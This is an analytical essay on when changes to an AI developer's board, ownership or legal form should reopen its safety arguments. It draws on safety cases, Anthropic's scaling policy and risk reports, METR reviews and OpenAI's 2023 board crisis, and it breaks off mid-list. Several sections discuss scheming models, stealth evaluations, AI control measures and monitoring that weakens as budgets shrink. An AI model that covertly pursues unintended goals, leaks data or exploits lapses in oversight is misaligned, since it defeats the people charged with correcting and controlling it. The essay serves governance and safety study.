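# When changes to an AI developer's board, ownership or legal form should reopen its safety arguments

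## What a safety argument is and how a company's governance enters it

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to train further, use internally and release to the public. A safety argument is the reasoning and evidence they offer for such a decision. Most of it concerns the model, including what it can do, how it behaves in tests and which safeguards surround it, but some of it concerns the company. A developer may assume that staff will keep monitoring the model after release, that someone has the authority to stop a release, or that the directors will not give up safety for revenue. Whether these assumptions hold depends on who controls the company and what the law obliges them to do. A safety argument can therefore stop holding when a company replaces directors, changes owners or rewrites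 its founding documents.

### Safety arguments and safety cases

A safety case is a structured safety argument that the developer writes down so that others can review it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides it into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a yearly chance below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The arguments break that goal into smaller claims, and the evidence, such as test results and reports from outside testers, supports those claims. The scope specifies the model, its users, its safeguards and the assumptions on which the rest of the case depends. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

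Safety cases come from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case covers one system, whereas a safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing all its models, setting risk thresholds and deciding on release. In a safety case, the developer must show that the model passed the framework's tests and, as Buhl and colleagues point out, explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

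*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI, and warns that they cannot rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence. These concerns are a good reason to trust any particular safety case less, but not to avoid writing the argument down. A developer that releases a model is relying on some argument anyway, and outdated assumptions are harder to find in an unwritten one.

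### A small example

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. An outside team spent about four person-months examining it in detail and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The basic argument of the safety case is as follows.

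| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The model could not cause severe harm even if its goals were misaligned. |
| Supporting claim about harm | To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. |
| Supporting claim about the model | The model lacks at least one of those two abilities. |
| Evidence | Published research and threat modelling for the claim about harm; five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness for the claim about the model. |
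| Assumption | Staff oversee the model at least as closely, and as effectively, as the company oversees its human employees. |

If severe harm requires two abilities and the model lacks one of them, the model cannot cause severe harm. That claim depends on an assumption about oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar supervision would need similar skill. Under weaker supervision, a less skilled model could do the same damage. The model would still fail the stealth tests, but those failures would no longer support the top claim.

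Barrett and colleagues thought the assumption was weak. They found no worked examples or formal threat modelling to support it, and they had counter-examples. In 2012, for instance, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, with no stealth involved, when a faulty software update sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Barrett and colleagues also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, so the case is better evidence of how such arguments are built than of how a company makes decisions. But they judged it unusually explicit for the field, and the corresponding assumption is probably harder to find in most published justifications.

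DeepMind had itself noted that economic incentives might lead a developer to oversee AI less strictly than it oversees people. The reviewers proposed tying the claim to a specific oversight arrangement and treating the safety case as inapplicable wherever that arrangement is missing. This makes the company's conduct a condition of the argument. Managers set the budget for oversight, the board chooses the top managers, and whoever controls the company chooses the board. A governance premise is a statement in a safety argument, written or unwritten, whose truth depends on who controls the developer and under what duties. For example, "Engineers review every change the model makes to the company's code" describes an operation, but the reliability of that review over time rests on the governance premise that nobody can cut it to save money without the consent of someone charged with safety.

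Testing the model cannot establish such a premise. Barrett and colleagues argue that test results give no assurance that an organisation will keep up its oversight or resist commercial pressure, and that only governance structures with defined powers to escalate and veto can protect safety judgements from that pressure. In *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, the UK's AI Security Institute also expects a full safety case to include arguments about safety culture and staff training. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes evidence about information security and emergency response.

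Researchers disagree about how much such arguments matter for the most capable models. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety depends on the organisation around it. They criticise earlier research for implying that arguments about organisational culture are relevant only to systems of low capability. They seem to be right. While a model is plainly too weak to do great harm, the developer can base its safety case on tests. Once tests are no longer conclusive, the case has to rely on safeguards that people must fund and run.

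### How an argument fails while the model stays the same

A safety argument concerns a model in a particular setting, and the setting can change while the model stays the same. Buhl and colleagues give a technical example, a sample safety case that allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in "scaffolding", the software that developers wrap around a model to help it carry out tasks. Once improvements have used up that margin, the developer must prepare a new case, even though nobody has retrained the model.

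Safety engineers faced the general problem long before language models. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) notes that evidence may stop supporting a claim because it reflects old assumptions about how and where a system operates, and that the effect of a change may not be obvious. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) reports that autonomous vehicle researchers contrast the "world as imagined" when engineers write a safety case with the "world as observed" once the vehicle is on the road.

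The organisation that runs a system is part of its setting too. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), traced the loss through seven steps over thirty years. One was the turmoil caused by reorganisation and funding cuts at the Ministry of Defence between 2000 and 2005. Another was a safety case, outsourced in 2004–5, that declared the aircraft safe and missed obvious risks. According to *The Nimrod Review*, financial pressure drove repeated reorganisations, which diluted the airworthiness regime while a major support organisation pursued a 20% cut in costs.

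The Nimrod inquiry supports the point that a shift in priorities at the top of an organisation can weaken safety work several levels down. Nimrod is not a clean example of a sound safety argument becoming unsound, because the dangerous design dated from the 1960s onwards and the safety case was already defective when it was completed.

A trigger is an event after which a safety argument must be checked again. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers name their triggers in advance, such as model updates, jumps in capability and changes in the scope of deployment. Their examples do not include a new board or owner, although they insist in the same review that deployment decisions need assurance about the organisation. A safety argument that depends on governance also needs a trigger for changes in governance.

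### The corporate terms

A company's board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive and makes the largest decisions. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders rather than themselves. Directors of an ordinary US corporation have traditionally had to maximise value for shareholders, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the sale of Twitter to show how this can bind a board. He says Elon Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached their duties, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum.

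Boards often delegate particular subjects to committees of a few directors. These committees can have strong powers. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. But a committee's strength depends on the documents that grant its powers and on who appoints its members.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must serve its stated purpose, and state attorneys general can intervene if they don't. A nonprofit can control a for-profit company, as OpenAI's does. Control here means the power to choose a company's directors or decide its major questions, whatever share of the profits the controlling party receives. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, points out that people charged with enforcing a mission may be largely unable to do so if they cannot appoint and remove the directors.

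OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. The law does not rank the three. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflicting interest and make a decision that some person of sound judgment would approve. A board is therefore safe from most lawsuits whether it delays a risky model to protect the public or weighs the same facts and releases it. A developer that writes "our directors must put safety first" needs some source for that duty beyond PBC status.

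Enforcement is also narrow. The directors owe no duty to the public beneficiaries as such, so a member of the public cannot sue on the ground that the company has betrayed its purpose. Only stockholders can sue over how the board balances profit against other interests. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a valuation of $500 billion, a listing cuts the stake needed from $10 billion to $2 million. Far more investors can then sue, and nothing in the Delaware Code stops them from arguing that the board gave profit too little weight rather than too much.

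Companies can also separate voting power from financial claims by issuing different classes of shares. One class may carry a claim on profits and no vote, another many votes per share, and another the right to elect certain directors and almost nothing else. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the company's directors through shares with a very small financial claim, according to the trust's lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It is a purpose trust, which means its trustees hold property for a stated aim rather than for particular people. Because it has no beneficiaries who can take the trustees to court, as an ordinary trust does, the founding document or the law has to give someone else the power to enforce the aim.

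### Three kinds of corporate event

Corporate events can reach a safety argument by different routes, and it helps to sort them by what has changed:

- When the membership of the board changes, the duties and powers stay as they were, but different people will vote on whether to stop a release.
- When ownership or control changes, every director may keep their seat, but someone with other priorities may now be able to remove them.
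- When the legal form or the founding documents change, the same people may own and run the company, but what they must put first, or whose consent a release needs, may be different.

A single transaction can change a company's board, ownership and legal form together. A buyer may install new directors and rewrite the certificate of incorporation in the same week, and a stock market listing can bring in both new owners and new voting rules. The name of a transaction is a poor guide to its effect, since a "restructuring" may shift power within the company or only reorganize its subsidiaries.

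The rules can also change without any act by the company. The 2017 edition of the Delaware Code had a section on the votes that PBCs needed for certain amendments and mergers, but the current subchapter has no such section. A developer that had relied on those voting requirements to keep its public purpose in place would have lost that protection through legislation, even if its board, owners and certificate had stayed the same.

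Many corporate events leave every premise true. If a director retires and an equally independent successor takes over the same powers, little has changed for safety, and a sale of non-voting shares may change nothing. Rechecking everything after each such event would waste reviewers' time and soon teach them to treat the check as a formality. But a developer that never rechecks is relying on promises from people who may no longer be able to keep them. So after each event, the developer has to establish which governance premises the event altered, and then how much of the safety argument to reopen. Reopening part of the argument means not relying on that part until someone has examined it again.

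## Listing the premises that depend on who controls the developer

A developer can work out which governance premises a corporate event has changed only if it knows what they were beforehand. The first step is therefore to draw up a register of these premises alongside the safety argument, before any such event. Doing this afterwards is harder, because people will disagree about what the argument relied on, and those who gained power from the event will have an interest in the answer.

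Each entry should state the premise in a sentence specific enough to be shown false, the safety claim that depends on it, the document or fact that currently makes it true, and who can change that document or fact. Suppose one premise is that the chief executive cannot release a model over the safety officer's objection. This rule is in the developer's safety framework, which the board can amend by majority vote. The entry should name both the board and the people who elect it, since they can also change the rule, though more slowly.

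Published safety arguments tend to leave readers to work out which premises depend on who controls the developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about the danger from misaligned models. They concern what the models could do covertly, how likely misalignment is, and whether the company would catch and limit the harm. None names the directors, the owners or the officer who would have to act.

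### Six types of premise

Governance premises fall into six types. A single safety claim often depends on several of them.

| Type | What it concerns | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who can stop a training run or a release | If one senior person objected tonight, could the release still go ahead tomorrow? |
| Duty | What directors must or may put ahead of profit | Would the directors break the law by releasing this model, or by holding it back? |
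| Information | What reaches the people with authority | Would they learn of a bad test result before the release? |
| Resources | Staff, money and computing power for safety work | Who could halve the monitoring budget, and who would have to agree? |
| Durability | Who can rewrite the rules | How many people would have to agree to delete this rule, and who appoints them? |
| Outside enforcement | Who outside the company can hold it to its word | If the company broke this commitment, who could make it comply? |

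A board that can dismiss the chief executive still has little power over a particular release if it learns of the release a week later. The register should record whether whoever has the power to stop a release can use it beforehand or only afterwards. It should also record what happens if they do nothing, because a release that goes ahead unless someone objects is much easier to get through than one that needs approval.

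According to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic's charter gives the company's purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors only have to balance that purpose against other interests. A safety argument can therefore rely on their freedom to delay a dangerous model but not on a duty to delay it, although the two are commonly confused. In the yearly report, the company assesses its own progress and the Long-Term Benefit Trust adds a commentary. The report is useful evidence of how the present leadership interprets the company's purpose, but it doesn't bind future leaders.

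People with authority can act only on what they hear. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, in the version effective 8 July), sets up several channels for sharing safety information. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously and choose between at least two recipients. The board gets a quarterly summary, and prompt notice of any report that the company finds to be both substantiated and a material safety risk. At least 200 employees see each risk report without redactions. The weak point is that the board hears promptly about a serious breach only if whoever investigates it decides that it is serious. Sharing unredacted risk reports with so many employees makes a cover-up harder, but the board still depends on the investigator's judgment for prompt notice.

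Premises about resources can fail without anybody breaking a rule. Anthropic makes its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy, responsible for overseeing whether safety work gets enough resources. That duty does not by itself include setting the size of the safety budget. The company also publishes a roadmap of planned improvements in security, alignment and safeguards, but describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. New leaders could miss every goal, say so openly, and still be following the policy.

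Durability affects all the other types, because a rule about authority or information protects nobody if the person it constrains can delete it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The Trust can therefore object to a change but cannot veto it directly, although it elects most of the directors who vote. The company issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

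Version 3.0, the earliest of those five, dropped a commitment to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by defending the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei may be right, but the change creates uncertainty for anyone who had cited the old commitment in a safety argument, and Anthropic needed no new owner, director or legal form to make it.

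Outside enforcement matters most when everyone inside the company agrees to break a commitment. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with legal requirements, such as those of California's SB 53, in separate documents. SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties if they don't. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance document contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. If so, a safety argument about internal use cannot rest on legal enforcement of that document. It would have to rest on contracts, outside reviewers or public pressure, and only contracts can compel the company to act.

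### Marking the claims in a release

Consider an invented example. A developer wants to offer a model to the public through its own servers. In testing, the model could help someone with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon if nothing blocked the requests. It could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new one. The developer's argument for release might contain these claims:

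| Claim | Dependence on governance | What it assumes about the company |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot supply the expertise for a new weapon. | Low | Staff tested it competently and reported the results honestly. |
| Filters block nearly all requests for help with known weapons. | Moderate | Nobody loosens the filters to please paying customers. |
| Staff will find new ways around the filters and patch them within days. | High | The monitoring team keeps its people and its budget, and can change the product quickly. |
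| The company will withdraw the model if patching fails. | High | Someone has the authority to withdraw it, hears about the failure, and may put safety ahead of the lost revenue. |

The claim about the new weapon concerns the model as it was when staff tested it, so an outside team with access could repeat the tests and get much the same answer whoever owned the company. This claim still depends a little on governance, since a developer under pressure might test carelessly or stop looking once the results were convenient. The claim about withdrawal is a prediction about what certain people will do when withdrawal is expensive.

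Premises that depend on who controls the developer are hard to list because people at the company take them for granted and don't write them down. One way to find them is to suppose that a board that cares only about profit replaces the present one tomorrow, while the model, staff and published documents stay the same. The developer then goes through the safety argument and asks whether each claim would still be true in six months and, if not, who could have prevented the change.

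In the example, the test results would still hold. The filters would probably survive in some form, since a catastrophe traced to the product would be ruinous, but the board might loosen them where they annoyed customers with legitimate questions about biology. The monitoring team brings in no money and its successes are invisible, so a board looking for savings would cut it early, perhaps by ending night cover or leaving vacancies open. When deciding whether to withdraw the model, the board would compare the lost sales with the expected cost of lawsuits and bad publicity, and might wait for proof of harm. The register should therefore list three premises: that a particular officer sets the filters, that nobody can cut monitoring without that officer's consent, and that evidence short of proof is enough for withdrawal.

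The exercise assumes that profit-minded directors would keep every safeguard that customers, insurers or courts made worth its cost, not that they are reckless. It separates these safeguards from those that exist because someone at the company wants them, which are the only ones at risk when that person leaves. Because the exercise changes only the directors' motives, it finds premises about motives. It can miss premises about whether a well-meaning board is told what is happening and has the power to act. A second run, with conscientious directors who learn of each release from the news, should find most of these.

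The same marking can be applied to Anthropic's August report. Its claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities depends little on governance. Its claims that misalignment is unlikely, or unlikely to do much harm, depend on governance somewhat more, because they draw on the company's experience with its own training methods and on its own alignment assessments. The claims that depend on it heavily are that the company is "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, and "somewhat likely" to do so when the misalignment is pervasive and unknown. The report's safeguards include automated monitoring of internal use, sandboxes, review of code changes, and security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). People have to pay for all of these and keep them running. Anthropic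 is also less confident in its mitigations than in the models' limits, so a loss of governance would affect the weaker part of the argument.

The report's last claim, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, is partly a claim about insiders. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, developers should have controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from getting around the rules on use. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to it alone. Any developer that adopted such controls would need a governance premise about who could lift them, and that would presumably have to be someone other than the chief executive.

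### Who decides on a release

The safety frameworks of the three leading Western developers give different answers to the question of authority.

| Framework | Who decides | What those above them can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust receive each risk report after its approval. Both must approve it themselves if a comparison with the risks from other developers plays a major role. |
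| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | An internal governance body, such as a safety council, which must find the safety case adequate | The framework names no role for the board of Alphabet, the parent company. |

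At all three companies, the decision starts with executives or internal bodies, and the board gets involved afterwards, if at all. The authority premise behind an ordinary release therefore mostly concerns who chose the managers, who can remove them, and how fast. A change in the power to dismiss a chief executive affects release decisions even if nobody edits the safety framework. OpenAI did not update its framework when it restructured later in 2025, so a reader who relied on the document alone would have had an outdated picture of the company.

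Anthropic's exception gives the board and the Trust a veto in one situation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the risk report alone if the company judges that AI is imposing a high level of risk across the industry and justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models pose the same dangers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the condition in the February version more broadly, as covering decisions based partly on such a comparison. In the July text, the comparison must play "a major role". This difference could decide whether the directors get a vote, and the policy leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision the vote would check.

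The exception also doesn't cover the more ordinary danger that management wrongly concludes the absolute risk is low, in which case nobody above management has to approve anything. A register for Anthropic should therefore say that the board and the Trust learn of management's decision promptly and can respond through their other powers, not that the board signs off on risky models. Even then, they may learn of events late, since risk reports appear every three to six months rather than with each release. The company publishes separate analyses for significantly more capable models, but management decides which models qualify.

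The Trust can also obtain information by asking for an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewer. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for one on the August report. An unused power is weaker evidence than one with a record, because nobody has seen whether management would cooperate.

### How much weight these premises carry now

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not much persuaded by the safeguards or the alignment training.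 They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their text or veto its publication, though it made no redactions and their conclusions did not change. A reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish provides weak outside enforcement, but the findings were unwelcome enough that the reviewers seem unlikely to have deferred unduly to Anthropic.

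If METR is right, the July argument rested mainly on the claim that the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, which is the claim that depends least on governance. A change in Anthropic's board that autumn would have done limited damage to the case for those models, because new directors would not have made them more capable. If that claim stops holding, governance premises matter more, because the argument then depends on monitoring and mitigation, which METR had doubts about.

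The capability claim is already getting harder to support. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, this time from AI that automates research. But it also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had agreed with Anthropic's February report that the same type of risk was very low, but found the report's own evidence inadequate to establish this. METR was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests, that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do the research. Both times, an outside reviewer accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of what the models could not do, and that reason becomes less dependable with each new generation.

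These reviews also test the information premise. In May, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. The error was small, but the survey was part of the evidence for low risk, and nobody inside the company had corrected it before publication. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave the evaluators far more access, then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but the public still has to take the evaluators' word for much of the case, and "outsiders can check our claims" is true only of a few people, under conditions that Anthropic sets. Those conditions belong in the register because new leadership could change them.

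### What research on safety cases covers

Academic work on safety cases for AI gives some attention to the developer's organisation, usually as background. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it would behave well although it could do harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. They expect developers to move away from arguments about inability as models grow stronger, which fits the pattern in METR's reviews. Arguments from control measures come next, and these depend more heavily on governance.

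*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a safety argument can depend on who controls the developer. Its example is an AI agent that a developer uses internally and that might try to leak sensitive data. The three main claims are that a red team, playing the part of a hostile model, has drawn out the model's full ability to leak data; that the control measures remain at least as effective in deployment as they were in the tests; and that the developer has been cautious in extrapolating from the tests to real use. The second claim is partly about management, because controls that worked in a closely watched two-week exercise will be as effective a year later only if someone with a budget still cares about maintaining them.

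Work on dynamic safety cases comes closest to the idea of a register. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes linking each claim to indicators that staff update throughout a model's life, so that the developer notices when new data undermine the argument. Its worked example is a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, but a developer could track governance in the same way. The indicators could include the number of people on the monitoring team and the number of votes needed to amend the safety framework, although someone would have to read the company's documents to find the number of votes.

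The AI Security Institute's template and the review by Barrett and colleagues do call for evidence about the organisation, but in this literature the developer mostly describes the organisation once, when it writes the safety case. Later changes, such as a new owner, a new board majority or an amended charter, are largely missing. This is probably because most of the methods come from engineering, where the operator of a reactor or a railway needs a licence and a regulator reviews changes of owner separately. AI developers have no equivalent licence, so their safety cases would have to cover these changes.

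### Whether a safety case should rely on the company at all

Some engineers would object to listing these premises at all. They would say that the purpose of a safety case is to replace trust with evidence, and that a reviewer cannot inspect a director's intentions. If developers may cite their charter or their leaders' character, they can do that instead of testing because it is easier, and companies with good reputations will get away with weaker arguments. On this view, a safety case that would fail under a worse board was never sound, and the developer should strengthen it until it no longer matters who the directors are.

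A developer can replace premises about its directors' character with premises about who holds which powers. "Our directors care about safety" gives a reviewer almost no information, whereas a lawyer can check in an afternoon whether "the monitoring team can suspend the model without asking the chief executive, and only the trustees can remove that power." Premises about powers require less trust in the company. A developer should also prefer a claim about the model to a claim about the company wherever both would support the same conclusion.

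Offering a model through a company's servers continues for months or years, so the objection is wrong to treat a release as a single act. During that time, users find new ways around the filters, and the company changes the product and decides who gets access to which features. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations on biological weapons but declines to guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. It also commits to keeping its safeguards consistent with its risk reports, or else to tracking and reporting noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. The evidence in a safety case comes from before the release, but much of the safety depends on what people do afterwards, so the case depends on those people even if it does not mention them.

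Automatic mechanisms and outside custodians can make a premise less dependent on who controls the developer. For instance, a developer could give a third party the power to shut the model down. But someone can usually terminate the third party's contract, and the premise then depends on what that person does.

The objection mostly succeeds when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and the developer can no longer monitor its use, patch the copies or take them back. The developer's future conduct and ownership therefore matter little to that model's safety. The safety argument has to rest on what the model cannot do even after strangers have removed its safeguards. Few of the most capable models could meet that standard, so their developers keep the weights private and promise to look after them.

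## What OpenAI's 2023 board crisis showed about the board's power

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. Many people had relied on the premise that OpenAI's board could overrule its management, and the episode tested it. Much of the evidence came out only in 2026, when a federal jury in Oakland, California, heard a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused Altman and others of betraying its nonprofit mission. Former directors and executives testified about the crisis under oath. The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

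### Formal control before 17 November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its articles of incorporation, which Field describes in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, commit it to charitable purposes and rule out private gain. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money from investors, whose returns were capped. The nonprofit's board kept control of both. The directors had to serve the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that at least equals human intelligence) benefits all of humanity, and they had no duty to maximize investors' returns. Most of them were independent, and according to OpenAI (2023) the independent directors held no equity in the company. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

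The founders had discussed giving directors a say over individual releases. In emails from 2015, Altman proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. He also proposed bylaws requiring the directors' consent before the lab released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. By 2023, a separate Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had created, was responsible for reviewing risky models before release, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, a report from the trial.

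Tasha McCauley, who joined OpenAI's board in 2018, testified that she had thought the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors". But its ability to resist that pressure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, as Piedmont Exedra reported the next day.

### The five days

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023: Altman; Greg Brockman, who was the board's chairman and the company's president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and McCauley. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, as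 Field (2026) recounts in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.

The board told Altman of his removal on a video call on Friday and published a statement the same day. It gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and said this had hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities, but gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*. Nobody had warned Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the handling was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

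Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. The directors also held a brief call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but no merger followed. Sutskever testified that the other directors were more supportive of the idea than he was, which Toner has publicly disputed, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

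On Sunday the board issued a statement standing by its decision. That night it replaced Murati, who had by then rehired Altman, with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to join. Within days, more than 750 employees, nearly the whole workforce, had signed a letter to the board threatening to quit and join Altman at Microsoft. Murati was the first to sign, and by early Monday Sutskever had signed too.

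Employees also had money at stake. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* notes that the dismissal coincided with a tender offer, an arrangement for buying shares from existing holders.

On Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, as Altman and Taylor told staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. OpenAI had changed its chief executive three times in five days, and for much of that time it was unclear who could have approved or stopped a release. That uncertainty is one reason to freeze release decisions while control is in dispute.

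### Whether the board could remove the chief executive

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman. In December 2023 a committee of the new board, consisting of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. The company did not publish the full report.

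But the directors could use this power only when the board's membership allowed it. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not planned it because it was "not feasible". He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession, for reasons he could no longer remember. From outside, those departures would have looked routine. The board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive throughout, but a developer that recorded only this would have missed that the board could not use that power in practice until those directors left.

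The directors could dismiss Altman, but to keep him out they needed a successor whom the staff would follow, and they had not secured one. Murati's complaints had helped persuade the directors, but Toner testified that Murati did not tell her own team this. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that the outcome depended on her.

The crisis is only indirect evidence about the board's power to stop a release, because the directors did not try to stop one that week. Delaying one model for a month is a smaller step than removing a popular chief executive, and employees would be less likely to resign over it. But a board that cannot make a dismissal last has little leverage over a chief executive who ignores its decision on a release.

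### Whether the board was told what it needed to know

The former directors gave several examples of releases they had not heard about or had heard about wrongly:

- **ChatGPT, November 2022.** Toner testified that the board learned of the launch from social media, as the legal newspaper Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reports. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, said the board voiced "extreme concern" that management had released it without telling them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).
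- **GPT-4, 2023.** Toner said that the board did not know about the release beforehand, and that she learned Microsoft had put out a version without the Deployment Safety Board's approval.
- **GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023.** Toner said that OpenAI released this model without the Deployment Safety Board's review and that Altman had told the directors it needed none. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the review.

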